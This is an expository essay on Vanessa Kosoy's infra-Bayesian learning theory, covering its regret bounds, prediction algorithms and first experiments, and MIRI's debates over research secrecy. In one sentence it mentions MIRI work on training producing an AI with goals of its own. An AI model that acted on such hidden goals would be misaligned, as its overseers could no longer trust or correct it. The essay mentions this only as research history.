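In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy moved from one family of bandits to a general theory. In each round the agent takes an action, observes something and calculates its reward. A model assigns a credal set over observations to every action. An action can be a complete policy for a longer episode, so the framework covers some reinforcement learning.

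Several models may be true at once, because a vague model and a precise one can both fit the same environment. An agent with low regret against every model does about as well as the most favorable true model guarantees. This partly answers the complaint that maximin is too pessimistic, but it helps only if one of the agent's models is true and guarantees a worthwhile result.

The theory extends work by Dylan Foster and colleagues, who in 2021 introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to measure how hard it is to learn to act well. Suppose an agent has an estimate of how the world responds to each action and must choose *p*, the probabilities with which it will act. Some models would look almost the same as the estimate under those actions, so acting on *p* would reveal little about which of them is true. The agent should therefore choose *p* so that it doesn't lose much under any of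 them. The coefficient is the loss that remains:

dec_ε = min over *p* of max over *M* of [ best reward under *M* − expected reward of *p* under *M* ].

The maximum covers only models whose average squared Hellinger distance from the estimate is at most ε². Hellinger distance is a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart.

For example, suppose ten slot machines all seem to pay out half the time, but one of them may be slightly better. The agent's best choice is to play them equally often. If ε is 0.01, it could overlook a machine that pays out 54.5% of the time and lose about 0.04 payouts per round compared with playing only that machine. Halving ε halves the loss. With good estimates, ε shrinks roughly as 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, so the total loss grows as √*T*.

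Appel and Kosoy had to change the definition in three ways to allow for credal sets. They made the distance asymmetric, so that a model counts as close to the estimate if every distribution in the estimate is close to one in the model. If the estimate is a 40% chance of rain, a model that allows anything from 30% to 60% is at distance zero, because it could have produced the estimate. They also replaced the reward that *p* earns under the model with the reward it earns under the estimate, since nature may treat the agent better than the model's worst case. And they softened the cutoff at ε², because the original algorithm gave no guarantee for models just beyond it. In their "fuzzy" version, a model at twice the permitted squared distance can still count with half its weight. The result is

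dec_ε^fuzzy = min over *p* of max over μ of E[ best guaranteed reward under *M* − reward of *a* under the estimate ],

where *p* picks the action *a*, and μ gives the models weights that add up to at most one and keep the weighted average of the squared distance within ε².

The main theorem is about an algorithm that receives a new estimate in every round and acts on the *p* that minimizes the fuzzy coefficient. If *T* is the number of rounds, its regret is at most

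2*T* × dec_ε^fuzzy + α + 2*T*δ, with ε = √(β/*T*).

Here β limits the total inaccuracy of the estimates, α limits the total amount by which they overstate the agent's reward, and δ is the small probability that the limits fail.

With credal sets, α needs separate treatment because accurate estimates can overstate the reward by a lot, which they can't do in the ordinary theory. Suppose the true model guarantees that an arm gives a reward of at least 0.7, the arm always gives 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the true model in every round, but the agent always gets less than it expected.

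### A prediction market for estimates

The theorem needs a source of estimates with small α and β. Appel and Kosoy built one using a betting market, the idea behind Kosoy's 2017 forecasting theorem. Each model again has a bettor who wins if the model is true and the odds contradict it. They added a pessimist, who makes money whenever the odds overstate the agent's reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, which keeps the odds from staying wrong or overoptimistic for long.

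For a finite list of models, the total inaccuracy is at most ln(2 × number of models / δ), where δ is the chance of failure. With a thousand models and a 1% chance of failure, that is about 12, however many rounds the agent plays. An ordinary Bayesian learner has almost the same bound when one of its hypotheses is exactly true.

The new result provides a rate and covers decisions. The 2017 theorem did neither, which makes the new result the clearest sign of cumulative progress in the agenda. Kosoy was also encouraged that it connected infra-Bayesianism to logical induction, the source of the market idea.

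Appel and Kosoy also proved a lower bound on regret. Together with their upper bound, it nearly determines which problems are learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than some power of *T* below one. If the fuzzy coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the problem. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and good estimates are available, their algorithm learns it. But the two bounds can be far apart. When the coefficient shrinks as √ε, for instance, the upper bound grows as *T*^(3/4) and the lower bound only as *T*^(1/2).

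Appel and Kosoy tested the theory on two problems where their results could be compared with earlier ones. For the bandits in Kosoy's thesis, they improved the regret bound so that it grows linearly with the dimension of the hypothesis space, as in the classical theory, rather than with its square. The second problem was a robust Markov decision process, in which nature chooses each transition from a credal set. Tian and colleagues had studied it as a game against an unknown opponent, and their bound grew as *T*^(2/3) over *T* episodes. Appel and Kosoy's bound grows as *T*^(1/2) but depends more heavily on the number of states. With ten states, four actions and the same reward scale for both bounds, the new bound is lower only after about 40 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

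The paper does not consider computing time, and in every round the algorithm must solve an optimization problem over all its models. Appel and Kosoy left open whether any fast algorithm could match their bound for robust decision processes. Kosoy and Pathak addressed computing time for bandits in their October 2026 paper.

### Learning what is possible

Kosoy's next paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, from June 2025, also addresses nonrealizability, but it leaves out probabilities and rewards. A hypothesis lists the labels that are possible in each situation. For example, a program that compresses computer code could learn that in Python, only another equals sign can follow "2=" at the start of a file, while many symbols can follow "2==". The learner also predicts a set of labels. Its prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and no label that the true hypothesis rules out.

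A learner can detect that it wrongly left out a label when that label occurs. But it can't detect that it included an impossible label, because a label that never occurs might still have been possible. This makes some simple problems surprisingly hard. Suppose there are a thousand questions, and the answer to exactly one of them is always 1, while the others may have either answer. A learner that saw the full list of possible answers after each prediction could make at most one mistake, by predicting that both answers are possible until it saw a list containing only 1. Without the list, a learner may make 999 mistakes, because each mistake it detects eliminates only one candidate.

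In the classical theory, the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make over *N* rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *N*. Kosoy showed that using sets of labels adds an intermediate case, in which the number grows as about √*N*. Apple tasting has the same three cases, and she explained why by translating apple-tasting problems into hers. One of the learner's hypotheses must still be true, but it can leave most of the world unspecified, much like a rule that covers only the copied bits in her 2017 paper.

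### Prediction with limited computing power

The stringological papers of 2026 address limited computation, the first problem on Kosoy's 2023 list. Stringology is the study of algorithms for searching and compressing text. In the first paper, from March, Kosoy looked for predictors that run quickly, have a proven limit on their mistakes, and eventually predict a rich class of patterns almost perfectly. Solomonoff's method fails the first requirement because no computer can run it. Deep learning runs on computers and predicts text extremely well, but has few strong proven limits on its mistakes.

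One of her predictors uses LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s that divides a sequence into pieces, each the longest possible copy of something earlier in the sequence. To predict the next symbol, the algorithm finds every earlier occurrence of the current piece and picks the symbol that most often came next. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining occurrences, so the predictor makes at most 1 + log₂ *n* mistakes per piece in a sequence of *n* symbols.

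The Fibonacci word shows how low this limit can be. It is built in stages, starting with 0 and 01, and each later stage is the previous stage followed by the one before it, giving 010, then 01001, and so on. The word never becomes periodic, but LZ77 divides its first million symbols into about 30 pieces, so the predictor can make at most about 600 mistakes in a million predictions. The predictor needs little memory because it stores only the compressed sequence.

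In July, *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) extended the framework to other measures of complexity, including one that covers sequences in which regularly spaced symbols repeat earlier ones. The new predictor runs in polynomial time and makes few mistakes, but Kosoy had no useful limit on its memory use. In September, *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) covered sequences built by repeatedly interleaving shorter ones, as when the even bits follow one rule and the odd bits another. By restricting how the interleaving may work, Kosoy obtained a predictor that needs very little memory and time but handles fewer patterns. She left open whether this tradeoff is unavoidable.

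These predictors are the agenda's most practical algorithms so far. They address the easiest part of its problem, in which sequences follow exact rules without noise and the learner doesn't act. Infra-Bayesian agents would need similar algorithms that work with hypotheses describing only part of the world, and that choose actions as well as predict.

### From posts to papers

Appel and Kosoy's paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading peer-reviewed venue for this kind of mathematics. The Hebrew University accepted Kosoy's thesis for a degree. *Ambiguous Online Learning* and the stringological papers came out as preprints, which don't require peer review. Colleagues including Appel, Pathak and Marcus Ogren checked the first stringological paper for errors, as colleagues had for Kosoy's 2023 overview.

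The 2020 posts had also contained proofs. The papers gained rigor mainly from lower bounds, which show how much of a result is necessary and how much is an artifact of the method, and from comparing each theorem with the best earlier result. These comparisons make progress measurable. A reader can check, without accepting any of the philosophy behind infra-Bayesianism, that the dependence on dimension fell from quadratic to linear between 2024 and 2025. In 2023, Kosoy was still discovering only after publication that other people had studied her problems.

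Someone still has to write out the details, as Appel did for the 2020 posts. For the first stringological paper, Gemini and Claude used Kosoy's notes to write most of the text outside the introduction. The notes contained the algorithms and outlines of the proofs but omitted some steps. Kosoy reviewed the result and took responsibility for it.

The papers should also be easier for outsiders to read, because they use the established words "imprecise" and "robust" instead of the posts' "infra-Bayesian", and their introductions discuss robots, traffic lights and stock portfolios. A specialist in learning theory can follow them without having read the forum sequence. But none of the introductions mentions AI alignment, so a reader who wants to know why Kosoy cares about these theorems still has to go to the forum.

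### The first experiments

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues presented what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent. They worked from the forum, citing five posts by Kosoy, Appel and Brittany Gelb but neither the thesis nor the conference paper.

Fourteen of the fifteen authors contributed equally, and the other, Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago, was their mentor. They worked within SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, with funding from SPAR and the organization Kairos. None of them lists an affiliation with CORAL, ALTER or the Technion. A workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper, and the code is public.

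An infradistribution contains infinitely many a-measures, but the program stores only the corner points of the set, just as one can describe a polygon by its corners. This is enough because the infra-Bayesian update turns straight lines into straight lines and so never creates a new corner. In a test on four two-armed bandits, an agent given a single a-measure behaved identically to an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

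In another test, the first arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change in every round, so past results don't help predict the next one. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm because it has the higher minimum, 0.4. At worst, this agent loses 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always picks the first arm could lose 0.5. The Bayesian agents were each certain of one extreme case, and some of these cases favor the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm. The test therefore shows that an agent with a bad prior can choose badly, which Bayesians already accept.

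Their version of Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the other. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switches to one box at exactly that threshold. But the agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so, as they note, it has nothing to learn. Kosoy had argued that the interesting question is whether an agent can discover the rules by playing, and this experiment does not test that.

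The most informative experiment has two arms that pay out 30% and 70% of the time. In a "risky" world, the better arm also carries a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The two Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and plans for the worse case. One Bayesian agent is "greedy" and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling: it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. The table gives each agent's median regret at the end of a run.

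| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian agents' initial probability of risk | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, greedy | Bayesian, Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 28.8 |
| 99% | 1% | 9.6 | 609.6 | 595.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 39.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

When the Bayesian agents wrongly believed that danger was rare, about 65% of their runs included a catastrophe, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When danger was in fact rare, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, the same as choosing the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. The greedy Bayesian agent also did better on average. A catastrophic arm added at most 960 points to an agent's expected regret, so if 1% of worlds are risky, they add less than 10 points to the average.

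This is the problem of pessimism within a single credal set. The experimenters put the safe and risky worlds into one set, so the risky world determined every decision. They did not test Kosoy's remedy, a prior that also includes narrower hypotheses. The paper discusses existing research on robust reinforcement learning, but the experiment did not compare the infra-Bayesian agent with any other method built for worst-case planning. Such a method might have done just as well.

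The title's claim holds for the comparisons Aryal and colleagues chose, but these are tiny problems in which the state never changes, and the agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They acknowledge this and have begun work on decisions with several steps. The Bayesian agents in the risky worlds also had the true hypothesis on their list but gave it too little weight, so one catastrophe would have been enough to correct them. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that have no true and complete hypothesis to find, and testing it in that situation would require an environment too complicated for any of the agents to describe.

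## 2018 to 2026: What each program kept private

Aryal and colleagues could build their agent because the definitions they needed were on a public forum. But Kosoy has not published everything, and MIRI kept publishing some of its theory after adopting its secrecy policy.

Kosoy described her practice in December 2018, in the comment where she defended MIRI's right to keep secrets. She published the vast majority of her work, limited mainly by the time it took to explain it. If she thought a line of research would make AI more dangerous, she didn't pursue it. Most of what she kept private was early ideas that she never developed.

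This leaves Kosoy with few secrets to keep, but it only works if she can recognize a dangerous line of research near its beginning. MIRI thought nobody could do that reliably. In the same comment, she called for more public discussion of how to decide whether publishing something would help or harm.

### Kosoy's warnings

Kosoy's 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, repeats her 2018 warning that explaining why deep learning works could also help people build stronger AI. She wrote that alignment researchers could reasonably work on this if they were especially well placed and had "the discipline and judgement required to self-censor if necessary". She added that the same concern might apply to other parts of the agenda, but didn't say which parts or how a researcher should recognize a result that ought to stay private.

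In the spring of 2025 she refused to discuss a particular subject. Abram Demski had raised the possibility of developing safer AI technology that companies might adopt voluntarily. A commenter doubted that infra-Bayesian methods would soon compete with large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The commenter expected any competitive version to be a loosely justified change to how companies train these models to act as agents, intended to make them more cautious in unfamiliar situations. Few of the theorems would carry over, and little of the theory would remain except a general pessimism about uncertainty.

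Kosoy replied that she didn't see safer language-model agents as a viable route to aligned AI, and that researchers needed a theory of agents before they could be confident about any route. She didn't want to speculate in public about heuristic implementations of infra-Bayesianism because the subject "seems exfohazardous". An exfohazard is information that is safe for its holder to know but could do harm if it spread. The commenter accepted this but said the conversation could then make no real progress.

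The commenter had asked whether the theory has any practical use, and the answer Kosoy withheld may have been the best one. Readers can't tell whether she has a promising idea or only a general worry. A donor complained about MIRI in 2018 for much the same reason. Kosoy's refusal also revealed that she thinks such implementations might be powerful, although the commenter had already described the general approach.

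These statements suggest that Kosoy's working rule is to publish the foundations and withhold shortcuts that might make the ideas useful in practical AI systems, though she has never stated one. She doesn't withhold every algorithm a computer can run, since her 2026 papers contain fast algorithms for predicting simple patterns. She and Pathak also gave their notes on bandits to an OpenAI model, so she evidently didn't consider that problem sensitive.

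The experiments by Aryal and colleagues test only part of this rule. They show that outsiders can turn the published foundations into working code without Kosoy's help. But their program is a literal implementation, which calculates the value of every policy on a list and needs a separate, handwritten model for each type of environment. The shortcuts that Kosoy declined to discuss would presumably involve neural networks. Aryal and colleagues don't address that step, continuous state spaces, or large collections of hypotheses. Their results don't show whether infra-Bayesian ideas could make a large AI system more capable.

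The rule gives Kosoy little control, because she can keep her own ideas about implementation private but can't stop others from having similar ideas after reading the theory. Aryal and colleagues describe their work as a step toward learning systems that are "robust by design", and don't discuss whether publishing the code carries any risk.

### How MIRI's closed research ended

MIRI's secret work was mainly the project it had begun in 2017, which included searching for an alternative to gradient descent. In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress "steady and significant" but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software. By December 2019 it was disappointed with the concrete results.

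A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares said the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong, but he thought it had moved too slowly given how soon human-level AI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

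Soares had expected secrecy to speed up MIRI's research significantly. The project's failure doesn't prove him wrong, because nobody knows how it would have gone in the open, and he didn't list secrecy among the possible causes. But faster research was the main benefit that was supposed to outweigh the policy's drawbacks, and after three years MIRI had few results to show.

Secrecy also made the failure hard to learn from. In the 2020 update, Soares described the project's aim in one sentence and did not say what the team had tried or where it got stuck. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the EA Forum, complains that in some areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or how it turned out. The post calls MIRI's secrecy understandable and grants that Yudkowsky had linked to some papers on corrigibility that he considered failures.

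MIRI may have had a reason to stay silent even after the failure, since Soares and others still had some hope in the theory and may still have considered it dangerous. But other people looking for an alternative to gradient descent don't know which attempts failed, so they may repeat them. Alexander Turner had worried about this kind of duplicated work in 2018.

One result seems to have stayed private only because nobody wrote it up. In the 2018 announcement, Soares said he had solved the original version of the "tiling agents" problem, roughly the question of how an agent can trust a successor it designs. MIRI promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually", adding that Soares wasn't spending much time on papers. The review of 2018 still listed it as forthcoming, and the 2020 update doesn't mention it. Meanwhile, Sam Eisenstat's solution to another version of the problem, for agents uncertain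 about mathematics, had appeared publicly. MIRI's policy was meant to keep dangerous ideas private, but it also removed the pressure to finish writing up an ordinary result.

### The theory MIRI continued to publish

Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations work, predicted how much progress MIRI's 2018 publications would show, on a scale where 1 means limited, 2 weak to modest and 3 modest. The review of 2018 compares his predictions with his later assessments.

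| Area | Predicted | Assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| How an agent can model a world that contains it | 3 | 1 |
| How to trust a successor or a more capable helper | 2 | 1 |
| How to keep an agent's parts from working against each other | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

No area did better than Garrabrant had predicted. But MIRI had kept a larger share of its research private than he expected, and it warned that the scores were weak evidence of its overall progress. It made no new predictions for 2019 because it couldn't foresee what it would disclose. MIRI had therefore lost a way of checking its own judgment in public because of its policy of keeping research private.

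It still published useful work. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three outside collaborators released a series of posts on the danger that training an AI could produce a system with goals of its own. A revised version of Kosoy and Appel's paper on optimal estimators appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics* in 2020. Demski published several pieces on decision theory and probability that year, including one that explained an important consequence of logical induction for how agents should change their beliefs.

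The largest new piece of theory was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, published in 2020. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each thing the environment could do, and the resulting state of the world in each cell. If the rows are "take an umbrella" and "leave it at home" and the columns are "rain" and "sun", the table contains four possible worlds.

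Garrabrant's model starts with a set of possible worlds and allows many tables for the same set, whereas the usual Cartesian model starts with a fixed boundary between agent and environment. One table might treat a company as the agent and its customers as the environment, while another treats a single employee as the agent and the rest of the company as part of the environment. Garrabrant used relations between tables to define what it means for one agent to be part of another and for one choice to come before another. Kosoy and Appel's physicalism, published a year later, also does without a fixed boundary.

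In its 2020 update, MIRI named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year, and praised infra-Bayesianism for seeming to apply to an unusually wide range of problems. It reported the failure of its main closed project in the same update. Outsiders can't use these results to compare open and closed research fairly, because MIRI kept most of its other research private too and described its public work as unrepresentative of the whole. They can compare infra-Bayesianism only with the research MIRI made public.

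### A private project under Soares

MIRI's confidentiality continued after the failed project ended. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023) describes a team that Soares loosely mentored from September 2022. The team began with Kwa, Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and later grew to six, including Thomas Larsen, who had written the 2022 distillation of infra-Bayesianism. They talked with Soares for about four hours a day, one week in six.

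A team member later said they had been afraid that if the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, Soares and Yudkowsky's way of thinking could spread among them and eventually reach OpenAI. The worry was that this way of thinking might be useful for building stronger AI as well as for alignment.

Looking back, the team member put the chance that the approach was useful at about 15%. A useful approach had perhaps a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and 50% if it talked to many people without publishing, so the overall risk was between about 2% and 7.5%. The team member had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which made the overall risk between about 7% and 22.5%. All these numbers were very rough. An inexperienced team was unlikely to achieve much for alignment, so even a modest risk of speeding up AI could make the project harmful overall.

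The team member concluded that they had lacked enough evidence for this fear and should have shared more. Soares replied that he had never been confident his ideas would work, since most ideas don't, and had only thought it possible that some could speed up AI. He also said he had left decisions about sharing to Hebbar. Another participant in the discussion had heard that MIRI's confidentiality rules were "fairly paralyzing" for some people.

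By this calculation, researchers have the most reason for secrecy when they are most optimistic about their ideas. But people who rarely show their work to outsiders may stay too optimistic for too long. The team member wanted the project to become less private over time, because the team had developed specific research directions that outsiders could give feedback on without learning the whole way of thinking behind them.

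### The agent foundations team leaves MIRI

MIRI (2024) wrote in its year-end update that it had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Over the next two years, it looked for better plans and wrote up its general views on AI risk. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, but MIRI made no effort to expand it.

MIRI changed its priorities in 2023, and in its strategy update for 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll the median researcher expected human-level AI in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had thought they would. MIRI had said in 2018 that outreach was not its job, but now considered it its most promising activity. One staff member, Lisa, disagreed in a footnote.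 She thought research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that could support safety standards.

In June 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of research to produce significant results in time. Management had considered changing the team's focus or letting it continue as a separate, independently funded group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted that August, Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been unemployed for over a month and was asking readers to fund his research directly.

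The team's end is weak evidence about whether secrecy or openness works better, because its best-known work was public and MIRI's leaders had lost hope in all kinds of technical alignment research. Soares and Yudkowsky had concluded that people should first find ways to become more intelligent and leave alignment to their smarter successors.

### Does publishing theory help capabilities?

In 2018, MIRI argued for delaying publication on the grounds that nobody can predict which other ideas an insight will unlock. But unexpected uses can also be good, as they were with logical induction. The 2018 announcement quotes MIRI board member Anna Salamon recalling that the institute had tried "paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it. According to Soares, the theory found no use in machine learning. It did supply the betting-market method behind Kosoy's 2017 forecasting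 theorem and her 2025 regret bound with Appel. Kosoy had connections to MIRI and might have learned of logical induction even if it had stayed private, but its publication lets researchers who build on her theorems check every step.

MIRI also thought a new theory was more dangerous the more time was left before human-level AI. In the 2025 discussion with Demski, Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained. By MIRI's reasoning, she has more reason to keep her work private than its own researchers, who mostly expected human-level AI sooner. But a longer wait would also give alignment researchers more time to use what she publishes.

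A LessWrong author went much further than MIRI and urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI, including research meant to make it safe. The author argued that researchers should ask whether a result helps alignment more than capabilities, and that it almost never does, because far more people and money go into making AI powerful than into making it safe, and because a few small changes turn an aligned design into an unaligned one. The author also warned that even repeating a known idea can do harm by drawing attention to it. The author admitted that no system existed for sharing such research privately, and advised people to keep it to themselves.

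One critic replied that nobody can work out how to align AI without thinking about AI, and that people think badly under extreme secrecy. The critic also wondered how far the ban would extend, since music generators attract money to AI, models of monkey vision may inspire better image recognition, and Alan Turing's papers made the whole field possible.

Others answered that ideas are easy to come by, and that the valuable information is which ones work. They said researchers at AI companies have more suggestions than they can test, and mostly ignore any that lack experimental evidence or a famous supporter. One commenter added that people outside the leading companies easily overestimate how original their insights are, and that someone too scared to test an idea may keep overrating it. This commenter cited much of the work on Bayesian neural networks as an example of clever ideas that proved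 nearly useless in deep learning.

This is the strongest reply for infra-Bayesianism. For almost six years the theory consisted of definitions and proofs, with no experiments suggesting it would improve a real system, so an engineer looking for better performance had little reason to study hundreds of pages of mathematics. By the same argument, Kosoy could probably speculate safely in public about heuristic implementations, since an untested suggestion from her would be one more among thousands. Reporting that such an implementation worked would be riskier, and at least one of the critics agreed that people should think twice before publishing a training improvement they had tested.

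Another critic of secrecy argued that it rests on the false idea that a lone genius will solve the problem, when most scientific progress comes from many people building on each other's work. If only the experts of 2012 had been given access to later advances in machine learning, almost everyone who went on to contribute would have been shut out. Letting a small trusted group read the secret results would not solve this, because the group would be overloaded and most of the important ideas would probably come from outside it. Einstein was a patent clerk when he published his first great papers, and he could not have written them if physicists had shared their work only among professors at a few universities. Because capabilities researchers share their results freely, secrecy among alignment researchers would put them further behind.

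A defender of secrecy replied that the number of central ideas in a field matters more than the number of people needed to apply them. Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 by showing that a single number measures how much information a channel can carry, whatever the type of message. Once someone publishes an idea like this, thousands of others can work out the consequences. The defender argued that if a similar idea exists for AI, a small group could find it and would be right to worry about releasing it. Opponents pointed out that engineers made steel long before they understood the chemistry, and that deep learning succeeded mainly through more data and computing power while its theory lagged. They also doubted that any practical technology would have arrived much later without Shannon.

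Kosoy's agenda fits the defender's description unusually well. She told the commenter in 2025 that she wanted to create a theory of agents that engineers can use, as people had done with the theory of information. If she succeeds, the foundations may matter more for capabilities than any shortcut she is withholding, and her rule would keep the less important part private. If engineers can build powerful AI without such a theory, as they have so far, publishing the foundations is much less risky, but it is also harder to argue that alignment needs them.

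One participant defended the idea that some information is dangerous but stressed how hard such information is to identify. Identifying it requires guessing about future technology, and people who guess badly may not find out for years. This difficulty applies to Kosoy's case-by-case decisions as much as to MIRI's general policy.

### No known use in more capable AI

No public report describes anyone using infra-Bayesianism to make an AI system more capable. The only known implementation is the small one by Aryal and colleagues. The closest it has come to wider influence is in Michael Cohen's research on cautious agents. According to the commenter who debated Kosoy in 2025, Cohen has mentioned infra-Bayesianism about once, apparently as a source of intuition and without using its theorems.

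This is only weak evidence that publication was safe. AI companies don't reveal all their methods, and an engineer who borrowed the general idea of planning for the worst case could have found it in older work on robust control. MIRI also worried about consequences five or ten years after an idea appeared, and the first technical posts on infra-Bayesianism are only six years old. For most of that time, very few people understood the theory and it had no practical algorithms, so it could hardly have helped anyone build stronger AI. Those obstacles are now shrinking, since the recent papers are easier to read and anyone can download working code.
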